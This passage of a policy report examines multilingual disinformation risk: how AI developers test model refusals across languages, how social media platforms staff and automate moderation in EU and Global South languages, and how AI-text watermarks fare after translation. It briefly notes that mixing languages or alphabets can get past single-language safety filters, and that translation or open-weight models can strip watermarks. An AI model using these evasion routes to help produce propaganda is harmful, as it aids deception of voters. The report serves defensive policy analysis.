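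The Forum also advises developers to publish results by language and to compare AI judges' ratings with human ratings in each language. The Singapore-led joint test shows why, since its AI judge disagreed with human annotators much more often in Japanese than in Mandarin. The Forum warns that attackers can get past filters trained on text in a single language by mixing languages in one prompt or writing a language in a different alphabet. People running influence operations could use the same methods to request propaganda.

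Its advice to use tests written by native speakers matters even more for disinformation than for weapons. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any country, though the Forum points out that local laws and access to materials affect how dangerous they are. Whether a news claim is false depends much more on place and time, so a test needs people who know the local news, and it goes out of date quickly.

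Measuring how much the model helps is harder. For weapons, the Forum wants developers to compare what a person can do with and without the model. With disinformation, the same Swahili text could reflect very different amounts of help. A Kenyan who wants to lie about a Kenyan minister already knows the language and the politics, so a model mainly saves time. A Russian working on the same lie may gain fluency they could not easily get elsewhere. In either case, only readers could judge whether the text was convincing.

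Some of the brief's precautions are less necessary for disinformation tests. Test questions about weapons can themselves be dangerous or subject to export controls, so developers keep them secret and limit who can work on them. But propagandists could come up with most false-news prompts themselves. Developers could share many of these prompts with local fact-checkers and universities, though they would need to withhold some so that future models don't train on the answers.

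Nobody can thoroughly test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so the Forum proposes tiers, with full testing for priority languages and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. It wants tests of deliberate attacks to cover more languages, since an attacker can pick any language. For disinformation, this suggests testing refusal in as many prompt languages as possible, and testing the quality and persuasiveness of the output in the languages of countries where an election or conflict is approaching. For example, a developer might reasonably treat Swahili as a priority language before Kenya's 2027 election.

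## What social media platforms do in languages other than English

Platforms can look for false stories or for the accounts that spread them. Finding false stories usually takes people or software that can read the audience's language, while finding fake accounts depends less on language.

### How a platform finds false posts and fake accounts

Automated filters check most posts first. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds. Rate limits restrict how quickly an account can post, whatever the language. Matching software looks for copies of text, links, pictures and recordings that Meta has already found to break its rules. It can recognise a picture whatever language the post is in, but it may miss translated text, which is no longer a close copy. AI classifiers assess new material, and Meta built some of them for particular languages.

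Human reviewers look at posts that the software selects or that users report. Meta's reviewers together cover more than 80 languages, and about 4,600 of them worldwide handle nudity and other material that can be reviewed without knowing a particular language.

Many false political posts break no rule, so outside the United States Meta relies on independent fact-checkers and shows a post to fewer people if they rate it false. Facebook did this to almost 9 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Software handled 78% of them, presumably by finding copies of claims that fact-checkers had already rated. By contrast, "trusted flaggers", organisations that EU countries approve to report illegal content, sent Facebook only 12 notices in the same six months that it classed as misinformation.

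Investigators looking for an influence operation start with the accounts. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company removes networks for coordinating and using false identities, regardless of what they post. Investigators at platforms, like those at AI companies, need to understand the language mainly to work out a campaign's purpose.

### Moderators per language in the EU

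The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to report on their moderation every six months. The reports must include the languages the platforms' moderators know, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

The table uses Meta's figures for the first half of 2025 and X's for April to September 2025. "Users" means people on Facebook in the EU countries where the language is the main one. Meta's reviewers also cover Instagram, so the ratios are useful only for comparing languages.

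| Language | Facebook users (millions) | Meta reviewers | Reviewers per million users | X moderators with this primary language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 2.3 | 56 | 24 | None listed |
| German | 37.1 | 635 | 17 | 69 |
| Bulgarian | 4.5 | 60 | 13 | 1 |
| Italian | 36.5 | 343 | 9 | 1 |
| Hungarian | 7.1 | 56 | 8 | None listed |
| Romanian | 12.6 | 84 | 7 | None listed |
| Polish | 24.5 | 135 | 6 | None listed |
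| Lithuanian | 2.2 | 11 | 5 | None listed |
| Latvian | 1.1 | 3 | 3 | None listed |
| Maltese | Under 1 | 1 | Unknown | None listed |

Meta has more content reviewers per user for Croatian than for German, so smaller languages aren't always worse staffed. But Polish has about a third as many per user as German, and Latvian about a sixth. Irish has none, though most Irish speakers also post in English.

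X has 1,275 moderators for the whole world, and 88% of them have English as their primary language. Even counting second languages, X lists no moderators for 12 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch, Romanian, Hungarian and Swedish.

A widely spoken language can also have too few moderators for the amount people write in it. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared moderator numbers from 2023 and 2024 with the volume of posts in each language. Relative to post volume, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. At that time, 16 million of X's EU users, or 14%, had no moderator for their national language, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*.

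The total number of EU moderators has since fallen at two of the largest platforms. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, none of them dedicated to Maltese or Irish. By August 2026 the number had fallen 41% to 3,738, according to Social Media Today. That is one moderator for about 50,000 users. Software alone made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in the first half of 2026. Social Media Today also found that Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in its March 2026 report to about 5,900 in the next one.

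### Error rates by language

Having fewer moderators would matter less if automated moderation worked equally well in every language, but the published figures are too incomplete to show whether it does. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the transparency reports of the eight largest platforms in the EU for the second half of 2025. All eight had to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language. Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave figures by language, and X covered seven languages.

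The overall figures are also hard to interpret. Facebook reported a recall of 52%, meaning its software caught about half of the material it should have. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' videos and comments but 99.96% for adverts. The gap is so large that YouTube probably calculated the two numbers differently.

Meta also publishes the share of automatic removals that it later reversed. In the first half of 2025, this was 24.7% for Maltese posts on Facebook, 23.1% for Italian, 10.7% for English and 5.9% for Slovenian. A low rate doesn't prove that the software works well, because Meta reverses a removal only if someone appeals or notices the mistake. Irish, for example, had no reviewers and a rate of 6.3%. The figures also exclude harmful posts that the software missed.

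Outsiders can't easily find out how platforms moderate posts in each language. *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to report the language of the posts they moderate.

### Field studies in Africa, Asia and South America

The DSA's reporting rules cover only the EU, so evidence about other regions comes mainly from people who use or moderate the platforms. For *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) spent 18 months studying four cases: Maghrebi Arabic (the Arabic dialects of North Africa), Kiswahili, Tamil, and Quechua (an Indigenous language family of South America). Its researchers interviewed users, digital rights advocates, language activists and others.

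CDT studied the moderation of Maghrebi Arabic through interviews, focus groups and online surveys, and found that many companies take a single global approach to moderation. This is a particular problem for Arabic, because someone who grew up speaking Gulf Arabic may struggle with a Moroccan post that mixes dialect with French. The number of Arabic moderators a company has therefore doesn't show how well it can moderate each dialect. The Kiswahili study surveyed frequent users and, according to CDT's *December U.S. Newsletter*, also interviewed moderators, creators and rights advocates in Kenya and Tanzania.

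These methods are good at showing why moderation fails, but they can't measure how often it fails. People who have had posts removed unfairly may also be more willing to take part.

Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. The experts blamed a lack of investment and technology companies' monopoly on user data, as well as the shortage of data. A university in Nairobi, for example, could label Kiswahili posts to train a better classifier, but it would need the platform to share them.

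Translating posts for English-speaking reviewers is cheaper than hiring native speakers, but it changes the results. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* compared people's judgments of whether posts broke Facebook's rules when the posts were in the original Mandarin or in English translation. English speakers reading the translations judged the posts' harmfulness differently from native speakers.

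### AI detectors, watermarks and labels

Current detectors of AI-written text aren't good enough to help platforms find fake accounts in every language. As described earlier, they can miss half or more of AI-written texts, and some work poorly outside English. Error rates by language are much harder to find for detectors of cloned voices, so there is little basis for judging a suspicious recording in Hausa or Khmer.

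Watermarks offer a more reliable signal if the AI developer cooperates. A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. *ChainMark* (2026) tests a method that does this by assigning each piece of text to one of several states and restricting which states can come next. In one version, there are five states, and only two of the five can come next. Ordinary text follows this rule about 40% of the time by chance, while watermarked text followed it at least 88% of the time. After machine translation into Chinese and back, 23% to 27% of the signal remained.

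Whether that is enough depends on length. A standard test gives a text of $n$ pieces the score

$$z = \frac{(\text{share following the rule} - 0.4)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6}}$$

A text of 200 pieces scores about 13.9 before translation. If a quarter of that score remains after translation, the text scores 3.5, which fewer than one in 1,000 human-written texts would reach. The score of a 50-piece social media comment would fall from 6.9 to 1.7. A platform that flagged every comment scoring above 1.7 would catch only about half of the translated AI comments and would wrongly flag about 4% of human ones.

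Translating text into Chinese and back is also a mild test of a watermark, because the text returns to its original language with many of the same words. If an operator has a model write in English and then translates the result into Hausa, almost none of the English words remain, so this kind of watermark would probably disappear.

Watermarking also reduces text quality more outside English. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested a small Llama model that watermarked Wikipedia paragraphs by rewriting them. A strong watermark changed the meaning more in Spanish, French and Russian than in English, although the tool that measured meaning may work better in English. In any case, an operator running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

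Visible labels work in any language the platform's app supports, but each label is attached to a particular post. A screenshot of a labelled picture sent to a WhatsApp group lacks the file data that identified the original as AI-made. Platforms could also measure how often labels survive reposting, but they seldom publish such figures.

### Platform policies and what has changed since 2024

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and replace it with Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. In its report on the second half of 2025 under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) describes its European practices but says it is still evaluating whether to keep them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has agreed to advise on expanding Community Notes to other countries, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports,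 H1 2026* (2026). Community Notes needs enough volunteers who write in each language, and finding them could be difficult for Latvian and much harder for Tigrinya.

Meta has also relaxed some of its content rules. Tech Policy Press reports that the company defended this to EU regulators as a way to allow more debate, and that Meta has disbanded its civil rights team. A study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited in a publication from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science, found that Meta cut content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. Removing fewer posts also avoids some mistaken removals.

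In September 2025, TikTok (2025) listed its priorities as protecting elections, labelling and watermarking AI content, and working with fact-checkers. X relies on Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers. In its 2025 report, X describes searching for prohibited posts during elections and investigating coordinated accounts. Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI-made or AI-altered video.

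WhatsApp is harder to moderate because it encrypts private messages, so neither its filters nor its moderators can read them unless a user reports one. It limits forwarding, which slows rumours in any language. Its public Channels are easier to oversee, and the European Commission lists a first DSA report for them in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* lists YouTube and WhatsApp, but not X, among the services that report every six months under the disinformation code.

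A platform's public reporting depends partly on which governments demand it. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists post-election reports for the EU, reports that Brazil's electoral court requires, and others for India, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey, but none for any African country. Meta has also gone from publishing its global reports on removed networks quarterly to publishing them twice a year.

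### Sharing leads with AI developers

In March 2026 Meta reported removing a Russian network that used AI-generated content and posed as grassroots news in sub-Saharan Africa. The description closely matches the Facebook pages of the "No Bell" operation that OpenAI exposed, although Meta didn't name the pages or mention OpenAI in its summary.

Meta reported in August 2026 that it had removed 24 accounts and pages belonging to another Russian network, which it found after reviewing information from OpenAI. The network had invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, said to be based in Israel, with an index that supposedly measured how independent countries really were. On Instagram, AI-generated analysts talked to the camera. The operators had spent about $6,400 on adverts, partly in Guatemalan quetzales, but had only about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram.

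Meta could add information that OpenAI couldn't see, such as who ran the pages and who paid for the adverts. Such leads are useful in any language, so they could help most where moderators are scarce.

### Scale, cost and behaviour

Platforms argue they can't hire enough people to read everything. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. Meta says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of what people post on Facebook and Instagram. But it counts hundreds of billions of posts per quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. A global average also doesn't show whether the mistakes mostly affect speakers of a few languages.

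The platforms' better argument is that they can find influence operations through behaviour. Every influence network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some form, and Meta still found them through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. One commercial network based in Israel ran campaigns in countries including France, Togo, Angola and Iran. It had more than 1,000 Instagram accounts, many of which used AI to post comments that made its main accounts look popular. Its operators called this method "Mother-Child" and used the same tactics everywhere, so an investigator who recognised the pattern in French would have a good chance of recognising it in Portuguese.

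However, Meta can count only the networks it catches, and it doesn't catch them all early. It usually blocks the adverts of Doppelganger, a Russian operation aimed mainly at Germany and France, before anyone sees them. Another network, which Meta thinks foreign freelancers ran for Russian clients, targeted France and seven African countries, including Mali and Senegal. By the time Meta removed it, about 184,200 accounts followed its pages, the largest page audience of any network in the report. The operators had first attracted followers with harmless patriotic adverts and only then added politics, which may explain the delay better than language does.

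Looking for fake accounts also doesn't help when real supporters post the messages, which Schroeder and colleagues expect to happen in Ethiopia. Someone who reads Amharic then has to judge whether the claims are true.

The cost argument is weaker for the EU than it sounds. Based on the 2025 figures, Meta would have needed roughly 1,400 more reviewers to give every official EU language at least as many per Facebook user as German had. Its EU total fell by more than that, about 1,800 moderators, between its two 2026 reports. German's ratio may not be the right target, and the calculation assumes that everyone in a country speaks its main language. It also leaves out languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, for which the DSA does not require a count of reviewers.
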